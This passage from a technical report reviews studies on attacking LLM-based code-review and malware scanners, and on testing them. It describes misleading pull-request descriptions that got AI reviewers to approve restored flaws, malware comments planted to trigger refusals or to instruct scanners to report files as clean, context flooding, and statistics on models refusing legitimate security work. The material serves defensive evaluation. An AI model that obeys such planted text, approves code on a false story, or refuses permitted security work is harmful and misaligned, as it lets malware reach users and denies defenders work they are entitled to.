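None of the 15 descriptions is a neutral control. The short, bland note comes closest, but it is meant to discourage scrutiny. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to compare how well the descriptions work, but not to measure how many flaws an agent would have caught with an honest or neutral description, or to calculate a conditional attack success rate.

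The prompt asked the agent to review the pull request but did not mention security, because Melo and colleagues wanted to see whether agents would raise security concerns unprompted. That is a useful test of a general code reviewer, but the results are probably too pessimistic for a dedicated security scanner. The prompt's list of steps also omits the tool that fetches the title and description, although the paper describes the agent as seeing both. Testers should record whether each agent read the misleading description, because an agent that never opened it would appear to resist it.

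The paper's largest gap is that it reports results only for malicious pull requests, so an agent could get a perfect refusal rate by rejecting everything. The security-reason rate partly guards against this by requiring the agent to identify the real problem, but it doesn't measure how often the agent blocks legitimate pull requests. Datadog considers an extremely low false-positive rate essential for a tool developers use every day.

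The original fixes could supply some of the missing harmless samples. A tester could start with the vulnerable version of each project and submit the real fix, with an accurate description in the same style as the misleading ones. Other samples should be real cleanup and compatibility changes, because a scanner that learns to flag those descriptions will probably also reject harmless changes that they describe accurately.

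### Telling the model that the code is safe

In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 247 vulnerable files and, as harmless code, 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. One prompt was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file had a flaw, and two suggested or asserted that it was safe. Any false claim was in the reviewing model's own instructions, which a model has more reason to trust than a stranger's pull-request description.

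The table compares the neutral prompt with the one that asserted that the file was safe:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" | Real flaw identified, neutral | Real flaw identified, "safe" | Fixed files flagged, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% | 68.4% |
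| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% | 92.8% |

GPT-4o mini's flag rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, but it had been flagging nearly every file, fixed or not. Even under the neutral prompt, the models barely distinguished vulnerable files from fixed ones. The team checked the explanations by hand and found that most flags on vulnerable files named the wrong problem. When told that the files were safe, DeepSeek V3 raised 106 fewer flags but correctly identified only about 9 fewer flaws. By contrast, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost most of their correct findings.

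Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongly asymmetric, because false reassurance hid many flaws while false warnings added few false positives. For GPT-4o mini, they calculate a 114-fold difference. But the model already flagged 96.8% of fixed files, so its false-positive rate could rise by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the ratio mostly reflects that limit. A fairer comparison would show how the reassuring prompt changed verdicts on the fixed files, but the published figures omit this.

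Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on 435 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. They varied the stated author, the wording of the task and the result of a supposed earlier check. Across 48 comparisons, each one-point change in recall came with a change of about one point in the false-positive rate (the fitted slope was 0.994). The context mostly changed how often models flagged code, whether or not it was vulnerable. An attacker would still benefit from context that makes a scanner flag less code, because it would also flag less malware.

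### Attacks on working review tools

Mitropoulos and colleagues also tested the attack on real products. In the first version of their paper, they asked GitHub Copilot to review 34 pull requests that restored old flaws but were described as security improvements. Copilot approved 6 and gave mixed advice on 6 more. When instructed to ignore the description, it caught the flaws in all 12. The team had chosen flaws that all four models in the earlier experiment missed when told that the code was safe, so 12 of 34 isn't an estimate of the attack's success rate for flaws in general.

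A later version of the paper, retitled *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tests Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, on 33 restored flaws from 20 projects. The attacker could revise the story up to ten times in response to the reviewer's objections. Unlike Melo and colleagues, the team included a version without a misleading story:

| Version of the pull request | Approved by Claude Code (of 17) | Approved by CodeRabbit (of 16) |
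|---|---|---|
| No misleading story | 1 | 3 |
| Misleading story, revised after each rejection | 17 | 15 |
| Same, with the description removed | 5 | 11 |
| Same, with the description, commit message and code comments removed | 1 | 3 |

The tools could recognise 29 of the 33 restored flaws, but they missed 28 of those 29 when the pull request included a misleading explanation. Removing only the description wasn't enough to expose the flaws, particularly for CodeRabbit, because the commit message and comments contained the same explanation. In two CodeRabbit cases, one of these alone was enough to get the flaw approved.

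The team also tested whether the attacker had succeeded by luck. It resubmitted each rejected pull request that had no story ten times. Claude Code approved 4% of these repeats and CodeRabbit 8%. For 17 flaws that had needed revised stories, the team also generated ten new stories each without using feedback. At least one new story worked for 7 of the 17, but none of the successful ones passed five repeat reviews. Revising stories in response to the tools' objections therefore helped more than repeated attempts.

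Melo and colleagues reversed each fix in the version of the project that had just received it, so the original flaw almost certainly returned. In the first version of their paper, Mitropoulos and colleagues reversed fixes in the latest code, where a newer protection might block the attack, and they acknowledge that they didn't prove the flaws were exploitable again. This uncertainty matters less when comparing pull-request descriptions, since the code change was the same.

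### Why the comment study found so little

False descriptions had large effects in these studies, whereas Thornton found no significant effect from false comments. But comments can mislead detectors too, as Wu and Nita-Rotaru showed with comments tailored to the code. Four other differences could help explain the contrasting results.

Thornton asked for a security review, while the SEVRA-Bench prompt didn't mention security. This difference may explain part of the gap, but Shahriar and colleagues told their simulated reviewer to act as a security reviewer, and false information in the pull request still hid many flaws.

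Thornton's programs were short, while the SEVRA-Bench agents faced whole repositories. Size does affect detection. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that detection fell to between 12% and 18% for files over 3 MB, regardless of their comments. But size alone can't explain why an agent rejects a change under one description and approves the same change under another. A large codebase might make the agent rely more on the description because checking the code takes more work, but it isn't necessary, since Shahriar and colleagues found large effects with single functions.

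False claims may be more persuasive when the model can't check them. In a short, self-contained program, the model can usually check a comment against the code, but a pull request can refer to things outside the code, such as an old decision or another company's software. This explanation fits the most effective SEVRA-Bench stories, but nobody in these studies varied checkability on its own.

SEVRA-Bench kept only pull requests that had fooled a baseline agent, which must have lowered scores on the benchmark. Thornton didn't filter programs this way. This filtering can't explain the Claude Code and CodeRabbit results, because those tools rejected most of the same changes without the misleading description.

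An experiment could distinguish between these explanations using all 150 reversed fixes, including the easy ones. It would compare a security prompt with a general one, a short extract with the full repository, and a false claim in a comment with the same claim in the description. It would also vary whether the agent could check the claim. For example, the author might claim that another function already validates the input. In one version, the agent could open that function and see that it doesn't. In the other, the function would belong to an outside service that the agent can't inspect.

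Every setting also needs a neutral statement of similar length. Four factors give 16 settings, so testing 150 changes with both a false and a neutral statement, three times each, would take 14,400 reviews per model, before adding harmless changes. The important result is the difference between reviews with the false statement and reviews with the neutral one. If a security prompt removes most of that difference, the prompt was the main cause. If the difference disappears only when the agent can inspect the function, the main cause was whether the agent could check the statement. The tester can then recalculate the results using only changes that fooled a baseline agent, which would show how much selecting those changes exaggerates the effect.

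A smaller version of the experiment could change one factor at a time, but it would miss effects that appear only when factors are combined. For example, a large repository might matter only when the evidence against the description's claim is buried in it.

### Checking the author's claims

Melo and colleagues propose that a reviewer list the claims in a pull request, then check each against the change, the surrounding code, the tests, the commit history or independent evidence. They didn't test this. For the date-formatting package, the claims might be that the new lines record usage statistics and that the team approved them. The code would contradict the first claim, because the lines read a login token. An ordinary program could check the second by looking for a recorded approval of that exact change from someone authorized to give it.

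The difficult cases are claims that the scanner can neither confirm nor refute. Rejecting every pull request that contains one would block a lot of honest work, since developers often refer to private discussions. It seems better for the scanner to judge the code as if the author hadn't made the claim, and to ask for evidence if the change would be unacceptable without the claim.

The check itself can also go wrong. In one of the CodeRabbit cases, the tool searched a file for code that made certain text safe to display. It matched a comment that the attacker had planted and approved the change, although the code was still vulnerable. A scanner should therefore confirm that the protection is in code that runs, and preferably test it.

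A pull-request description can mislead a scanner even when it is true. One of the attacks that Shahriar and colleagues tested added a general remark about the cost of false alarms and said nothing about the code. It made five open models miss between 50% and 92% of the flaws they had detected without it, and three commercial models miss between 25% and 33%. Some of this effect may come from adding any information, because the comparison version had no pull-request information. A claim checker would not catch the remark, because nothing in it is false. To protect the verdict, the scanner would have to pass on only verified claims relevant to the change and leave out the author's original wording.

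Removing the whole description is simpler than checking its claims, and in the tests on Claude Code and CodeRabbit it restored detection to its original level. But a description can help a scanner notice behaviour that doesn't fit the purpose of a change, which the code alone might not reveal. A trial could compare the same scanner when it reads the full description, no description, and only verified claims. If the scanner catches as many harmful changes with no description as with verified claims, and wrongly rejects no more harmless ones, checking claims isn't worth the extra work.

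## Refusals, size limits and files the scanner never reads

A scanner can also miss malware that its model could recognise, because the model refuses to answer or the scanner cuts the file short or skips it. In our date-formatting package, the lines that steal the login token might be near the end of a file that the scanner stopped reading halfway through. A tester who gave those lines directly to the model would record a detection that the deployed scanner could not make.

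### Text meant to trigger a refusal

In 2026, security companies found malware containing text that seemed intended to make a model refuse to analyse it. The refusal can come from the model or from a separate safety filter that some providers run.

In September, the security company ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs a program that fetches more malware, but one of its comments contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET infers that the group wanted to trigger the safety guardrails of an LLM-based scanner. This seems likely, since it's hard to think of another use for the comment. But ESET doesn't report that the target had such a scanner, or that any scanner stopped reading the script.

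The other case is a June campaign that put credential-stealing packages on PyPI. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a malicious JavaScript file that opens with a long comment containing fake instructions to the model and material that safety policies prohibit. Socket warns that this can cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines", but doesn't report testing it on one. The post shows Socket's AI scanner flagging a package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the file with the comment, so the example doesn't show how the scanner would have handled it.

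Accounts of the comment differ. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* quotes another company, StepSecurity, which found an instruction in the text for models to report the package as clean. Socket also mentions fake instructions, so both accounts could be right. Zscaler lists a false clean verdict as "observed" in this file, but the analysis it quotes shows only that the file contained the instruction, not that a scanner obeyed it.

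The best evidence that such text works is in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026). Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave several models a file from the same family of attacks. Claude's safety filter blocked the answer in every set-up, including the chatbot and the coding agent Claude Code. Gemini's filter blocked the answer when Cohen used the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and flagged both the malware and the planted text. Sometimes a model had begun to describe the malware before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

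This shows that the file can stop some models from answering. It doesn't show that any company's scanner let the file through, because Cohen tested models and general-purpose tools. Cohen also gives no results for the same file without the planted text, so the malware itself may have caused some of the refusals. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports a small test in which inert text of this kind had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, although the model refused to help with readable code that behaved like malware.

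Models sometimes refuse legitimate security work even when nobody is trying to provoke a refusal. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find flaws in mobile apps, safety blocks occurred in 24 of 96 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 runs with Opus 5. None occurred in 276 runs of three agents based on other companies' models. Finding and triggering a flaw probably prompts more refusals than classifying a file, so a scanner's rate could be much lower. A block didn't always end the run. Seven of the 42 affected runs with Opus 5 still triggered a flaw, so testers should record the final outcome as well as each refusal.

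### Scoring a missing verdict

Suppose a scanner flags a harmful package, then refuses to analyse a copy containing refusal-triggering text. If the pipeline fails open, the package gets through and the refusal counts as a successful evasion. If the pipeline fails closed, the refusal counts as resistance. The same rule applies to other missing or incomplete verdicts:

| Failure | Successful evasion if the pipeline... | Resistance if the pipeline... |
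|---|---|---|
| Refusal | treats no answer as no problem | holds the code for another check |
| Timeout | lets the build continue | keeps the build waiting or stops it |
| Malformed answer | assumes "benign" when it finds no label | treats the answer as a missing verdict |
| Truncation | accepts a "benign" verdict on the part that fitted | detects the cut and holds the code |
| Skipped file | clears the package after reading its other files | detects the gap and holds the package |

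Truncation is especially easy to overlook because the model returns an ordinary verdict on whatever part of the file it received. To detect truncation, the pipeline has to compare what it sent with what was in the file.

Leaving failed scans out of the results can be misleading. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), some models returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained 1,000 or more misleading comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its detection rates. Suppose a scanner flags 80 of 100 malicious files, passes 10 and gives no readable answer on the other 10. Excluding those last 10 gives a detection rate of 89%. The share of files actually stopped is 80% if the pipeline lets them through (fails open) and 90% if it blocks them (fails closed).

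Testers should report files stopped by a verdict separately from files held without one. A hold without a verdict protects users only until somebody decides what to do with the file, and that person gets no explanation of what might be wrong with it. Harmless files held this way count as false positives at the gate, even though the model never classified them as malicious.

### Large and encoded files

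Attackers can also overwhelm a scanner with text. ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malicious code.

Cloudflare's results suggest that script size affects detection, but they don't establish exactly why. The models it tested detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 KB and few of those over 3 MB. Cloudflare had shortened 47 of its 100 scripts to fit the models' limits, which may have removed some of the malicious code. Models also missed malicious code in files that did fit, and Cloudflare attributes this to the large amount of harmless code around it. The large and small scripts were different programs, so other differences between them could have contributed.

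Noirot Ferrand and colleagues designed CASHEWS to make large JavaScript files readable. One of their examples is a compromised package with over 100,000 weekly downloads, in which the attacker had encoded the malicious code as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. The file was 4.5 MB, too large for many models.

CASHEWS processes a file before the scanner's model receives it:

1. It decodes hidden text, repeating the process if one layer conceals another.
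2. It separates the bundled modules and any programs hidden inside text strings.
3. It keeps the code that could affect sensitive operations, such as sending data or running commands, and removes other code when it judges this safe.
4. It shortens very long names, strings and lists.

It also removes comments, so it should delete the block of text that Socket found, though the team doesn't report testing this.

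If the result is still too large, a fallback option sends the model only the three most suspicious pieces. The team tested CASHEWS on 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens, 166 of them malicious. It used three models, each in a scanner that makes a single call to the model and in a multi-stage scanner based on SocketAI. Unread files counted as benign, as they would in a pipeline that fails open. The table shows two of the six combinations:

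| Scanner | Input | Files read | Malicious files missed | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Original | 69.7% | 34.3% | $4.67 |
| | CASHEWS | 78.5% | 24.1% | $4.34 |
| | CASHEWS with fallback | 100.0% | 15.7% | $9.34 |
| Multi-stage, GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 85.7% | 28.3% | $50.37 |
| | CASHEWS | 92.0% | 22.3% | $44.05 |
| | CASHEWS with fallback | 99.4% | 20.5% | $51.46 |

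The paper's main claims are that CASHEWS lowers the miss rate by up to 18.6 percentage points and saves 34.6% of the cost of analysing large files, but no single setting achieved both. The 18.6-point improvement came from DeepSeek with the fallback, which doubled the bill. The 34.6% saving is an estimate based on shorter inputs, after subtracting the cost of running CASHEWS. DeepSeek's actual bill without the fallback fell by only 7%, because the scanner now read files that it had previously skipped. That extra spending seems worthwhile, since the scanner can't detect anything in a file it skips.

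Even when DeepSeek's scanner read at least part of every file, it missed 26 of the 166 malicious ones. The malicious code was sometimes in a piece ranked fourth or lower, which the model never received. False positives stayed below 3% in every setting.

Preprocessing can also hide evidence. On the full set of 4,884 files, most of them much smaller, the multi-stage scanner with GPT-5.6 Luna missed 9.5% of the malware when it scanned the original files and 13.1% when it scanned them after CASHEWS with the fallback. The published rates imply that its misses fell from 47 to 34 among the large files but rose from about 185 to 286 among the others. The team therefore recommends CASHEWS mainly for large files.

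Socket funded the work, and its staff labelled the packages. The paper doesn't test adaptive attackers, but it acknowledges that someone who knows how CASHEWS works might arrange a file so that the third or fourth step removes the malicious part. A tester should therefore check what reaches the model as well as whether the shortened file fits.

### Datadog's two-stage scanner

In Datadog's BewAIre, a cheap model first labels each change suspicious or benign, and a stronger, more expensive model investigates only the suspicious ones. The stronger model can read other files, list earlier commits, check the author's account history and look up the packages the change would install. It can also look for suspicious commits that someone has quietly reversed.

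The published results are Datadog's own. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that the second stage raised accuracy on 690 test changes from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to 0. Those accuracy figures correspond to 18 errors before and one after. Since no false positives remained, the last error must have been a malicious change that BewAIre passed.

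The second stage never receives code that the first stage clears as safe. An attacker therefore only has to fool the cheaper first-stage model, and evasion tests should concentrate on it. Datadog made the first stage more likely to flag code for this reason. After the model accepted some imitation Datadog web addresses as genuine, Datadog also added an ordinary program that checks addresses against a list of imitations.

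By the rule of three, zero false positives in 690 changes allows a true rate of up to about 0.43%, or 43 false alarms in a week of 10,000 pull requests. The limit is somewhat higher because some of the 690 changes were malicious and couldn't produce false positives. In their earlier post, Lamb and colleagues gave a false-positive rate of 0.03%, which would mean three false alarms a week. A test of a few hundred changes can't establish a rate that low, but months of use on live pull requests could. They describe such a trial but don't publish its counts.

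Whole packages are often too large for the investigating model. Datadog's original approach sent the full package when it fitted and otherwise fell back on the first stage's verdict. Doutre and colleagues compared this with three alternatives on a collection of malicious packages:

| What the investigating model receives | End-to-end accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole package, if it fits | 94.1% |
| The piece that the first stage flagged | 93.7% |
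| Every piece, with one malicious verdict enough to flag the package | 94.9% |
| A map of the package and a tool for opening files | 95.2% |

The accuracy figures combine the share of correct verdicts with the share of runs that finished without an error, so a scanner gets no credit for a failed run. But they cover only malicious packages, so they don't measure false alarms. The best and worst differ by 1.5 points, but the post doesn't give the number of packages, so the difference could be chance. Datadog chose the map partly because it eliminated runtime errors and greatly reduced the number of tokens.

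With the map, the model decides which files to open, so an attacker could try to make the harmful file look uninteresting. Splitting the package could separate the lines that read our login token from the lines that send it. BewAIre's first stage also splits large changes. Lamb and colleagues mention limits on the number of pieces but don't explain what happens to code beyond those limits.

Datadog reports that the updated system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages, but the test didn't include evasive variants. The company describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figure. Datadog's security testers have tried to fool BewAIre with prompt injection and other deception, but the company hasn't published their success rate.

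Doutre and colleagues estimate the cost at 2.5 cents for a typical package and 7.2 cents for one larger than 90% of packages. For both figures, they assume that the first stage clears 95% of packages, so the cost would rise if that stage flagged more packages.

### A correct alarm that came too late

A scanner can read a change, reach the right verdict and still fail to prevent the attack. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes how, in February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, opened a pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories. The account had hidden a command in a file's name, and an automated job in the repository was written in a way that would run it.

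The job tried to run the command 17 seconds after the pull request opened, but the command failed. BewAIre's alert arrived 16 seconds later. The attacker opened a second pull request 18 minutes after the first, and this time the command ran within 15 seconds. Two minutes after that, the attacker used the access to add a harmless commit to the repository.

BewAIre flagged both pull requests, so a detection test would record two true positives. But the job didn't wait for a verdict. Other controls limited the damage, as Datadog's settings prevented the attacker from changing the main branch or approving pull requests, and the job had no access to critical secrets. A tester should record when the verdict arrives and when the submitted code could first do harm. If the harm can come first, a faster scanner might help, but making the job wait for the verdict is more reliable.

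### Causing each failure on purpose

Testers can check how a pipeline handles refusals without writing text that triggers one. They can temporarily replace the model with a small program that always refuses, then submit a harmful sample that the scanner normally flags. If the sample gets through, the pipeline fails open. Testers can also make the program exceed the time limit, return half an answer, or return a sensible explanation with no label. The program should also simulate an outage at the model's provider, since an attacker could submit code while the service is down.

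These tests show what happens after a failure, but not how easily an attacker can cause one. To measure that, testers need the real model and the usual four copies of each sample, with refusal-triggering text in the evasive and harmless ones. The original and neutral copies show whether the malware causes refusals without that text. Suppose the evasive text causes refusals on 54 of the 180 samples that the scanner originally flagged. The conditional attack success rate is then at least 30% if the pipeline fails open. If it fails closed, those refusals add nothing to that rate, but they add 54 files to the review queue.

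To test size limits, testers can place the same harmful lines at the beginning, middle and end of a harmless file, then vary its length. If the scanner misses only the lines beyond a certain point, it is probably cutting the file there. If detection also falls in files that fit within the limit, the surrounding code may be distracting the model. This comparison can separate the two explanations for Cloudflare's results. Testers should also put related lines on either side of a boundary where the scanner splits the file.

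To test for skipped files, testers can move the harmful code into an install script, an excluded directory or a file type that the scanner doesn't support. With a scanner like SocketAI, which reads at most 20 files, they should also try putting it in a file beyond that limit. Each variant must still carry out the theft. The scanner should list every file it read in full, read in part or skipped, so that testers can compare the list with the package's contents.

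Resubmitting the sample once the fault is gone is also worthwhile. BewAIre stores package verdicts so that it doesn't scan the same package twice. If a scanner of this kind stored a failed scan as "benign", a brief outage could leave a malicious package approved indefinitely.

### What failing closed costs

ESET, Zscaler and Cohen all advise further checks when a model gives no verdict. This is sensible but can create a lot of work. If 1% of Datadog's 10,000 weekly pull requests ended without a verdict, people would have to examine 100 more a week. At npm's volume, the same rate would mean about 216 a day.

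The refusal rate could be much higher for security software. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". A scanner's refusal rate could be quite different because it classifies files rather than answering requests for help, but harmless code can contain the same words.

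A test of failing closed therefore needs harmless files that might trigger refusals, such as security tools, malware-detection rules and test data for a chatbot's safety filter, which may legitimately contain requests for weapons. Cohen recommends treating text designed to manipulate a scanner as evidence against the file, and testing with the same files would show how often that rule blocks harmless ones.

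Attackers can also exploit a scanner that fails closed. They could submit many harmless pull requests containing text that triggers refusals, which would fill the review queue and delay real work. ESET warns that attackers might deliberately trigger human reviews to take advantage of the delay.

To reduce the work, the pipeline could try automatic checks before involving a person, such as removing the comments and scanning the file again, trying a different provider's model, and running static analysis. But these checks need their own evasion tests. If the second model is weaker than the first, an attacker could trigger a refusal just to send the file to the weaker model. Testers should run the harmful samples through the whole fallback route, including the human reviewers at the end, since a reviewer who approves held files without reading them would let the malware through.
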